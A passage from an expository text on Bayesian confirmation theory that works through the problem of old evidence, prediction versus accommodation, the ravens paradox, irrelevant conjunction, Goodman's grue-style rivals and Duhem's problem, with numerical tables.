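Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, argue that there was never a problem. In their view, Glymour made two mistakes. He considered one hypothesis alone, although Bayesians normally compare several, and he forgot that P(E|H) is how probable E would be if H were true. For example, we may know that John won a lottery and still say that his winning would be very improbable in a fair draw. Similarly, a doctor who has a positive test result still uses the test's known likelihoods, not 1, to calculate how probable a disease is.

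On the same reading, 43 seconds is highly probable given general relativity and improbable given Newton's theory, so the anomaly in Mercury's orbit supports general relativity no matter when astronomers discovered it. Mortera and Thompson cite a calculation by William Jefferys and James Berger (1992) that puts the Bayes factor at about 30.

Comparing theories does not by itself answer Glymour. If P(E) is 1 in a person's credences, then P(E|H) is 1 for every theory she thinks possible, and the ratio between any two is also 1. Any answer has to come from reading P(E|H) as a supposition, a proposal Glymour had already considered when he discussed credences other than a person's actual ones. The comparison does remove some of his difficulties, though. Physicists can often work out what a theory implies about Mercury without deciding which year to go back to, and the catch-all drops out when they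 compare two theories.

Other difficulties remain. Newton's theory with no further assumptions implies that there is no anomaly. If the standard error of the measurement were 2 seconds, an anomaly of 43 seconds would be more than 21 standard errors away, and the factor would be vastly larger than 30. A factor as small as 30 makes sense only for a rival with something to adjust. Astronomers did consider such rivals. Some looked for an unseen planet near the sun, and in 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with the 2.00000016th power of distance instead of the square, a number he picked to fit Mercury. Suppose that a theory with an adjustable power makes every anomaly from −100 to 100 seconds equally probable. A measurement of 43 then favours general relativity over this theory by a factor of about 40, but that figure depends on the range we choose. So assigning P(E|H) for the rival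 theory may take as much judgment as assigning P(E) did for Glymour.

Mortera and Thompson's argument therefore answers the standing question well, as long as the question compares two theories and people can agree on what both imply. It does not explain why Einstein became more confident in November 1915, or what kind of probability the doctor's likelihoods are if she is certain that the test was positive.

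### Support as distinct from belief

In *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support* (2005), Hawthorne answers that Bayesians need two kinds of probability. Degrees of belief suit decision theory, but Bayesians also use them to measure how strongly evidence supports hypotheses, and he thinks using them for both causes the problem of old evidence. A degree of support is a relation between statements, and it doesn't change when somebody learns that one of them is true. A positive test result would support H1 over H3 by a factor of 8 even if nobody had ever done the test. Hawthorne denies that degrees of support are just the credences a person would have had in other circumstances.

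Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, defends this distinction with three stories about urns. In one of them, Clark draws a white ball from an urn of three balls and puts it back. Only then does he learn that someone chose the urn by tossing a coin. One possible urn held two black balls and one white, and the other held one black and two white. Clark had not thought of these possibilities before, and he reasons as anyone would:

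P(mostly black|white) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3

The likelihoods of 1/3 and 2/3 that Clark uses can't be his present credences. He has seen the white ball and is certain of it, so both likelihoods would be 1 and he would still be at 1/2. The 1/3 and 2/3 can't be his earlier credences either, because he had none about these urns. A defender of credences can still say that they are the ones he would have had at the start of his life if he had thought of the two urns.

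Climenhaga's second story blocks this reply. Ernest comes out of a large urn as a newborn, holding a white ball, and this is the first thing he ever learns. Years later someone tells him about the coin and the two possible urns. The right answer is again 1/3, but Ernest had no credences before he knew about the ball. In the third story, the colour of a ball drawn at the beginning of the universe determined whether conscious life would evolve. Any thinker who considers the question already knows that conscious life exists, so even an imaginary ideal thinker could not have lacked that evidence. The evidence still favours the mostly white urn by 2 to 1.

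These cases are artificial, but they make it hard to define every likelihood as somebody's credence. One could appeal to an ideal reasoner who has no evidence at all, not even evidence that she exists. Climenhaga replies that we would work out her credences from the urns, not from anything about her, so she adds nothing to the explanation.

Frank Ramsey objected that he could not perceive the relation that logical probability posits between two statements, and his objection still applies. In an urn example the setup determines the probabilities, but nothing similar determines how strongly general relativity is supported before any evidence. Climenhaga deliberately leaves much of this open. His account allows for several correct support functions, or for imprecise degrees of support, so subjective Bayesians could accept it too. But if there are several functions, they may give different answers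 about whether old evidence supports a theory, just as the doctor and her colleague disagreed about H2. The distinction solves the problem of old evidence but not the problem of the priors.

It also leaves the historical question to something like Garber's account. The support that E gives to H was the same in 1914 as in 1916, so a change in support cannot explain why Einstein's confidence changed. It changed because he found out in between how strong the support was.

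### Facts used to build a theory

The problem of old evidence does not show that only new predictions should count in a theory's favour, though people who think so might welcome Glymour's conclusion. A successful prediction also becomes old evidence as soon as scientists have checked it. The problem therefore does not help William Whewell, who gave successful prediction special weight in the nineteenth century, against John Stuart Mill, who thought that prediction's advantage over accommodation (fitting a theory to facts already known) was merely psychological.

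Garber accepts a limited version of the idea. If a person constructs a hypothesis to account for E, she knows from the start that it does, so she cannot later raise her credence in it by discovering this. Her first credence in the hypothesis already includes whatever support E gives. This concerns only the historical question. E may still support the hypothesis, and someone who did not know E could become more confident in it by learning E.

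How much support E gives depends on whether the theory had to be adjusted to fit it. Hall's power of 2.00000016 gives Mercury's anomaly a high probability, but some other power would have done the same for almost any other anomaly. The fit therefore gives little support to the general idea of an adjustable power, just as 60 heads give little support to a model that allows any bias. General relativity has no such adjustable quantity. Einstein knew about the anomaly and, according to scholars whom Mortera and Thompson cite, took it into account when he developed the theory. But his equations give the 43 seconds from the sun's mass and the orbit's size and shape, which astronomers had measured for other reasons. So the anomaly can strongly support general relativity even if it guided Einstein's search.

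Mortera and Thompson study the effect of order in a hypothetical murder trial based on a real Californian case. Police see the defendant running from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer. The dealer's blood is on his clothes, a witness saw nobody else, and he refuses to answer questions. These four facts raise the probability that he is the killer from 50% to 97%. He then says that he only witnessed the murder and that the killer was Samoan. About 1% of the local population is Samoan. Separately, a consultant reports that blood from an unknown person at the scene has a DNA profile about 300 times as probable for a Samoan as for a member of the other groups considered.

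The probability of the defendant's guilt stays above 90% if he knew about the DNA when he described the killer, but falls to 36% if he did not. The difference comes entirely from the likelihoods of his statement. Mortera and Thompson assume that a guilty man who did not know about the DNA would have a 0.05 probability of inventing a Samoan killer, whereas one who knew would be certain to do so. A truthful witness to a Samoan killer would describe one in either case. The statement therefore favours the truthful story by 20 to 1 if he did not know about the DNA, and favours neither story if he did. The probability of the blood on his clothes, given either story, does not depend on when that story was thought of.

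Scientific theories differ from the defendant's story in that a physicist's reasons for proposing an equation don't change what the equation implies. Those reasons can still affect how much we should trust the reported fit. If researchers search through health records and notice that people who eat kumquats have better digestion, the link may be a coincidence and will probably look weaker in new data. The same figures would be stronger evidence if the researchers had proposed the link for independent reasons and then tested it. Prediction is therefore a useful sign that nobody tailored the theory to the data, but it adds no support for anyone who already knows how the researchers arrived at the theory.

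New data can also be less reliable than old data. Researchers who know what a theory predicts may unintentionally record or interpret their observations in its favour. Le Verrier, Newcomb and Doolittle could not have slanted their calculations towards general relativity, because the theory did not yet exist.

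## Applying the theory to four hard cases

Philosophers often test accounts of confirmation on four puzzles. The first is whether seeing a white shoe can support "all ravens are black". The second is whether evidence for a theory also supports the theory plus an irrelevant claim. The third is whether evidence can count against rivals designed to fit it, and the fourth is which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. The Bayesian method handles some of these better than others, and its answers depend on which rivals a person considers.

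### White shoes and black ravens

The ravens paradox follows from Nicod's condition, under which an object that is both F and G confirms "all F are G", and Hempel's requirement that equivalent statements share their evidence. A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so by Nicod's condition it confirms "all non-black things are non-ravens". That hypothesis is equivalent to "all ravens are black", so the shoe confirms that too. As Nelson Goodman pointed out, this would let us test claims about birds indoors.

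Hempel accepted the conclusion and tried to explain why it looks false. People who imagine looking at a shoe already know that it is not a raven, so they learn nothing about ravens from its colour. Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, think that Hempel found an important distinction but that his own definition of confirmation could not express it. On that definition, evidence that confirms a hypothesis by itself still confirms it whatever background knowledge a person adds. A Bayesian can distinguish between asking whether P(H|non-black and non-raven) is greater than P(H) and asking whether it is greater than P(H|non-raven).

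To answer either question, we need a rival to H and a way of choosing the object. Suppose the world contains 1,000 ravens and a million non-black things of other kinds. According to H, all the ravens are black, and according to the rival, 100 of them are not.

| Object chosen at random from | Observation | Probability given H | Probability given the rival | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
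| Ravens | It is black | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Non-black things | It is not a raven | 1 | 0.9999 | 1.0001 |
| Non-ravens | It is not black | The same on both | The same on both | 1 |

Checking the colour of a random raven, or checking whether a random non-black thing is a raven, could refute H by turning up a non-black raven. If the rival is true, the chance of this is 1 in 10 for the raven and about 1 in 10,000 for the non-black thing, so checking ravens is a far more efficient test. Ten thousand randomly chosen non-black things with no raven among them would favour H by a factor of 2.7, about as much as nine or ten black ravens. A shoe taken from a cupboard (third row) could not have been a raven, so its colour gives H no support.

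D, R, L and Z all rank the black raven above the non-black non-raven, because they always rank evidence for the same hypothesis in the same order. If H and the rival start with even odds, the black raven scores 0.03 on D, 1.05 on R, 1.11 on L and 0.05 on Z.

A black raven can also count against H. In 1967, I. J. Good gave an example in which we know that there are either 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds, or 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second population, so it strongly favours the hypothesis that not all ravens are black. If we had picked at random from the ravens alone, a black one would have favoured "all ravens are black", though only by a factor of 1.001. In Good's case the evidence against H comes from finding a raven at all, since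 ravens are ten times as common in the population with the white one.

Hempel replied that Good had relied on special background knowledge, whereas Nicod's condition was about what an instance confirms when we know nothing else. Good answered by imagining an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who thinks there are probably no ravens and would therefore be surprised to find even a black one. Fitelson and Hawthorne find this reply unconvincing, but they credit Patrick Maher with a sound counterexample, in which an instance fails to confirm a generalization even without background knowledge. Nicod's condition is therefore false on the Bayesian account. This blocks the derivation of the paradox but leaves open whether a non-black non-raven supports H.

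Most Bayesians have said that a non-black non-raven supports H, but only slightly. They imagine drawing one object at random from everything there is, and assume that non-black things are far more common than ravens. They also assume that learning that the object is a raven, or that it is not black, leaves the probability of H unchanged. Vranas (2003), in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, observes that hardly anyone had defended the assumption about learning that the object is not black, and argues that it is implausible. In the example above, it requires non-black things to be equally common on both hypotheses, so there would have to be 100 more non-black shoes, clouds and so on if all ravens are black. It is more natural to suppose that the colour of ravens doesn't affect how many ravens or other things there are. A non-black non-raven drawn at random is then equally probable on both hypotheses,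 so it is irrelevant to H, while a black raven still favours H by a factor of 1.11. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this observation to Mat Coakley.

Fitelson and Hawthorne do without any of these assumptions. They use three quantities:

- r is how many times more probable it is that the object is non-black than that it is a raven, if H is true.
- q is the same ratio if H is false.
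- p is the probability that a raven is black if H is false.

They then divide the likelihood ratio that a black raven gives H by the one that a non-black non-raven gives it, and prove that the result is

[q − (1 − p)] / (p × r)

A black raven is better evidence for H than a non-black non-raven exactly when this number is above 1. In the example with 1,000 ravens, r is 1,000, q is 1,000.1 and p is 0.9, so the number is 1.11. In Good's example, if none of the other birds is black, r is 10,000, q is about 999 and p is 0.999, so the number is about 0.1. In that case the black raven counts against H and a bird of another kind counts very slightly for it.

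Fitelson and Hawthorne think that in the actual world q and r are both enormous and nearly equal, which makes the result about 1/p. They accept that 1.11 is a small advantage for a single observation, but it grows with repetition. A hundred black ravens would give a likelihood ratio about 38,000 times as high as a hundred non-black non-ravens would.

Karmon (2026) objects that this compares equal numbers of objects, whereas people see far more non-black things than ravens. Suppose we keep the standard assumption and add the extra 100 non-black things to the world in which H is true. Each non-black non-raven then favours H by a factor of 1.0001, and someone who drew objects at random would see about 1,000 of them for every black raven. Together, those 1,000 objects favour H by a factor of about 1.105, almost as much as the one black raven does. Karmon's grandmother, who never saw a raven in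 the example, could then have had better evidence about the colour of ravens than Karmon has, because she had seen more of everything else. Karmon shows that this problem arises for almost any priors on which non-black non-ravens slightly support H, and concludes that they must give no support, for reasons that priors alone cannot supply.

The objection succeeds against the standard solution, but it is weaker against a Bayesian who thinks that the number of shoes doesn't depend on the colour of ravens. On that view, neither one randomly drawn shoe nor a thousand would give any support. Karmon reasonably doubts that people must have such priors for every pair of properties to which the paradox applies. But we shouldn't expect a general rule, because whether an instance supports a generalization depends on what else we know, as Good's bird example shows.

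### Irrelevant additions to a hypothesis

On the simplest hypothetico-deductive account, evidence that confirms H also confirms "H, and Mars has two moons". The same is true of relevance confirmation. If an added claim C is independent of H, of E and of their conjunction, then H and "H and C" give E the same probability. When that probability is higher than P(E), E confirms both.

Bayesians have usually replied that E confirms the conjunction less than it confirms H. On the difference measure, this takes one line to prove:

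D(H and C, E) = P(C) × P(H|E) − P(C) × P(H) = P(C) × D(H, E)

On the ratio measure, P(C) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so R doesn't change. For example, let C be the claim that the doctor's patient was born in the first half of the year, with a probability of 0.5. The positive blood test then gives these scores:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
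| H2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 0.43 |
| H2 and C | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 0.14 |

Adding an irrelevant claim to a successful hypothesis lowers its score on D, L and Z but leaves it unchanged on R. So anyone who gives this answer must reject R.

Earlier Bayesians had proved the result only for a hypothesis that entails the evidence. In that case D equals P(H) × [1/P(E) − 1], so it is lower for any less probable hypothesis, whether the added claim is relevant or not. Fitelson, in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, judged these answers inadequate and explicitly required C to be independent. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, weakened the condition to require only that adding C to H leaves the probability of the evidence unchanged. C may then be related to H in other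 ways, and P(C|H) replaces P(C) in the formula.

Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, thinks this kind of answer is only a partial solution because it depends on the choice of measure and still allows E to confirm the conjunction. He argues that the intuition against such confirmation is mistaken. The example gives some reason to agree. The test leaves the probability of C at 0.5, and the probability of "H2 and C" rises only because the probability of H2 does. People may object because they expect evidence for the whole to be evidence for each part. This is Hempel's special consequence condition, which relevance confirmation violates anyway.

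Jake Chandler proposed a different solution in 2007, based on contrast classes. On his view, to say that evidence supports a hypothesis is to say that it supports it rather than some alternative, which the context determines. The positive test favours "H2 and C" over "H3 and C" by a factor of 6. It doesn't favour "H2 and C" over "H2 and not-C", because the result has a probability of 0.6 on both. Mentioning the patient's date of birth invites the second comparison, so it sounds wrong to say that the test supports "H2 and C". This explains the intuition better than a lower confirmation score does, and it works with any measure of confirmation. But it implies that "E supports H" is incomplete without a contrast, which many Bayesians deny.

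Most measures still have difficulty with Crupi and Tentori's puzzle, in which adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis reduces the damage from unfavourable evidence. Crupi and Tentori require that an irrelevant addition reduce the support from favourable evidence and never reduce the damage from unfavourable evidence. Each of the eight older measures they examined violates one of these requirements. D and L violate the one about damage, and R violates the one about support. Z meets both.

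Fitelson suggested to Crupi and Tentori that irrelevant additions should dilute all evidence, favourable or not. They answer that if E refutes H, it refutes "H and C" just as completely. This is a good objection to D. If patients with H3 never tested positive, D would give a positive test a score of −0.40 for H3 but only −0.20 for "H3 and C". The objection is weaker against L, which gives both a score of 0.

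Crupi and Tentori also illustrate the puzzle with a dialogue in which a scientist protects a failing hypothesis by adding one irrelevant claim after another. On D, this can reduce the disconfirmation to almost nothing. On L, the positive test scores 0.16 for H3, and the score can't rise above 0.24, the value of R, however many irrelevant claims the scientist adds. A defender of L could reasonably tolerate an effect of that size, though Z still handles this case better.

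### Rivals built to fit the data

Goodman's own puzzle concerns predicates that nobody would normally use. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts the idea to ravens. A raven is "blite" if it is black and examined by, say, 2061, or white and not examined by then. Every black raven examined so far is an instance of both "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are blite", but the two hypotheses make different predictions about every raven not examined by 2061.

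"All black" and "all blite" give every observation up to 2061 the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and these observations never change the odds between them. By the law of likelihood, the evidence favours neither. Any difference in their probabilities comes from the priors. Suppose a person gives "all black" a prior of 0.5 and "all blite" a prior of 0.001. The remaining 0.499 goes to an ordinary rival, the hypothesis that one raven in ten is white at every date.

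| Hypothesis | Prior | After 1 black raven | After 100 black ravens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.998 |
| All blite | 0.001 | 0.00105 | 0.002 |
| One in ten white | 0.499 | 0.473 | 0.00003 |

The hundred ravens nearly eliminate the ordinary rival, but "all black" is still 500 times as probable as "all blite", as it was at the start. The probability of "all black" can't rise above 0.998 before 2061, however many ravens anyone examines. If the two hypotheses had started with equal priors, neither could have passed 0.5 before 2061, and the person would still have no reason to expect one colour rather than the other in 2062.

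On measure R, a black raven confirms both hypotheses equally, by a factor of 1.05. On D, L and Z, it confirms "all black" more, because these measures favour the more probable of two hypotheses that give the evidence the same probability. Several Bayesians have pointed out this second result, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they generally did not think it explained much. It depends on assuming that "all black" is more probable to begin with, and Goodman's puzzle is about whether that assumption is justified.

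The relevance account avoids one absurd result of Hempel's theory. "All ravens are blite" entails that a raven first examined after 2061 will be white, so on Hempel's theory a black raven today also confirms that prediction, whereas on the relevance account it need not. With the priors in the table, the probability that such a raven will be white is 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.499, or 0.051. After one black raven it falls to 0.048, because "all blite" gains much less probability than the ordinary rival loses. The black raven therefore confirms "all blite" but disconfirms its prediction about later ravens.

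Many philosophers have looked for a reason to exclude words like "blite". Quine thought that only generalizations about natural kinds, whose members resemble each other in the right way, gain support from their instances. (He also used this idea against the ravens paradox, since neither non-black things nor non-ravens form such a kind.) But mentioning a threshold doesn't make a property unnatural. Water is liquid above 0 degrees Celsius and solid below it, and nobody objects to that generalization. Goodman also pointed out that which words need a date in their definitions depends on which words a speaker starts with. If "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, then a speaker who learned "grue" and "bleen" first would need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

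Hawthorne defends the use of priors to reject contrived rivals. He says judgements of plausibility are more than whims because people can support them with conceptual arguments and broad empirical considerations. This seems right for ravens. We know a lot about feathers and pigments, and none of it suggests that they depend on the date when someone looks at them. If all unexamined ravens were white, there would have to be a mechanism that nobody has seen. But our knowledge of feathers and pigments came from earlier observations, and someone could construct a blite-like rival to each conclusion we drew from them, so at some point the reasoning must rest on a prior that no observation supports.

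Coherence does limit how much priors can favour such rivals as a group. Suppose someone gives 0.01 to "ravens are always black" and spreads the other 0.99 over hypotheses about when the first white ravens will appear, with half of it on year 1, a quarter on year 2 and so on. Each year of only black ravens refutes one of these hypotheses. After ten such years, the priors of the unrefuted ones add up to about a thousandth of the original 0.99, so "always black" has reached a probability of 0.91. The priors of infinitely many dated hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so the total for dates still to come must eventually become tiny. Anyone who gives "always black" a prior above 0 will therefore become confident of it if the ravens stay black. But if someone puts the whole 0.99 on 2061, black ravens before then will not change her mind.

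Unequal priors explain what a person with sensible priors should conclude, but not why those priors are sensible. This is an especially clear case of the problem of the priors, because no amount of data up to 2061 can make up for a bad prior. Bayesians who think rationality requires only coherence must accept that someone who expects white ravens in 2062 may be reasoning correctly. Those who disagree need a further principle, and nobody has found one that excludes "blite" without also excluding respectable hypotheses about change.

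### Blaming a theory or an assumption

Duhem's problem arises when a theory T and an auxiliary assumption A together imply a prediction that fails. It follows only that T and A are not both true. Duhem left the choice between them to the good sense of scientists. In 1979 Jon Dorling argued that Bayes's theorem could often settle that choice.

His best-known example comes from nineteenth-century astronomy. The moon appeared to be slowly speeding up, and John Couch Adams calculated that Newton's theory explained only about half of the effect. The calculation assumed that the tides had no appreciable influence. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption, because friction from the tides slows the earth's rotation and makes the moon seem to move faster.

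Let T be Newton's theory and A the assumption that the tides make no appreciable difference. Dorling gave T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent, which gives the priors of the four combinations. The likelihoods below reproduce his result.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of the observed motion | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
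| T and not-A | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| not-T and A | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| not-T and not-A | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

A single observation leaves the posterior of the theory T at 0.897, almost the same as its prior, but lowers that of the assumption A to 0.003. Logic alone gives no reason to reject one rather than the other. The observation disconfirms A far more than T on all four measures. For instance, L is 0.97 for T and 0.002 for A.

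The observed motion is nearly as probable if T is true as if T is false, so the observation is almost irrelevant to T. If T is true, A must be false, which has a probability of 0.4, and the tides must have just the right strength, which has a probability of 0.05. The probability of the motion is then 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02. If T is false, it is about 0.0206. If A is true, however, the motion is very improbable, because it requires a theory other than Newton's that happens to predict this amount.

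The posteriors depend greatly on that last judgement, the figure of 0.001. The next table varies it, and also exchanges the two priors.

| Prior of T | Prior of A | Likelihood given not-T and A | Posterior of T | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

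With Dorling's likelihoods, the observation counts mostly against A, even for someone who began with more confidence in A than in T. If the rivals to Newton's theory had made the motion as probable as the tides did, swapping the priors of A and T would swap how much the observation counted against each. If a successful rival theory had given the motion a probability of 0.5, the same observation would have been serious evidence against Newton's theory and would have left the probability of A unchanged.

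The figure of 0.001 is the likelihood of a catch-all hypothesis, since "not-T" includes every theory of gravitation that nobody had thought of. Mercury's orbit shows how much this can matter. Some astronomers who could not explain the orbit with Newton's theory blamed the auxiliary assumption that no unseen planet lay near the sun. That was reasonable while no rival theory of gravity predicted the orbit correctly without special adjustment. When general relativity did, astronomers blamed Newton's theory instead, although the observation was the same.

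Strevens is a critic of the calculation as well as a Bayesian. In 2001 he argued that it begs the question against people who think that Duhem's problem has no solution. Someone who doubts that evidence can bear on T separately from A will not grant a set of likelihoods that already says how it does. He proposed to isolate the damage that T and A suffer just because the observation refutes their combination. The posterior of T is then

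P(T) × [1 − P(A|T)] / [1 − P(T and A)]

and the same formula with T and A exchanged gives the posterior of A. For priors of 0.9 and 0.6, T falls to 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, and A to 0.06/0.46, or 0.13. These are the figures in the third row of the table, where every combination except "T and A" gives the observation the same probability. The rest of Dorling's result, including the theory's recovery from 0.78 to 0.90, comes from the assumption that rival theories of gravity would hardly ever have predicted the motion.

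When T and A are independent, Strevens's formula implies that their probabilities fall in proportion to how doubtful each was beforehand. T had a 0.1 probability of being false and A had 0.4, so A loses four times as much probability as T (0.47 against 0.12). The more credible hypothesis is always disconfirmed less, on D, R, L and Z alike. The measures disagree only about how to divide the blame. T's share of the two scores combined is 20% on D, 14% on Z, 8% on the logarithm of R and 28% on the logarithm of L, so anyone who quotes an exact share should name the measure.

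Darrell Rowbottom makes a different criticism, that Bayesians have no special advantage here. Popper's followers measure a hypothesis's corroboration, meaning how well it has stood up to severe tests. Rowbottom argued in 2010 that they can measure the corroboration of auxiliary assumptions too, and use it to decide what to revise. This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks only Bayesians can distinguish a well-tested theory from a doubtful assumption. But it doesn't show that the Bayesian calculation is wrong, and the two approaches will often lead to the same revision.

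More troublingly, the Bayesian treatment can justify almost any allocation of blame for a failed prediction. If someone starts with a probability of 0.9999 for a favourite theory and 0.6 for the assumption, Strevens's formula lowers the theory's probability only to 0.9998 after one failure. If she blames a new and equally doubtful assumption each time, the theory still has a probability of 0.98 after six failures and falls to about one half only after ten. With a prior even closer to 1, its probability would stay high through more failures. She can use the calculation to work out what follows from her prior opinions, but not to judge whether those opinions were reasonable.

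The best protection against this is to test the assumption separately. Hawthorne notes that auxiliary assumptions can themselves be tested as hypotheses, with their own likelihoods and simpler background assumptions. In the moon case, we can check whether the earth's rotation is slowing without relying on the moon's motion, for example by measuring the length of the day with an accurate clock. If the day is not getting longer, then A is probably true after all, and the person who blamed the tides has to look again at Newton's theory. A defender who blames a different assumption after every failure therefore faces a new test each time, unless she chooses assumptions that nobody can check.
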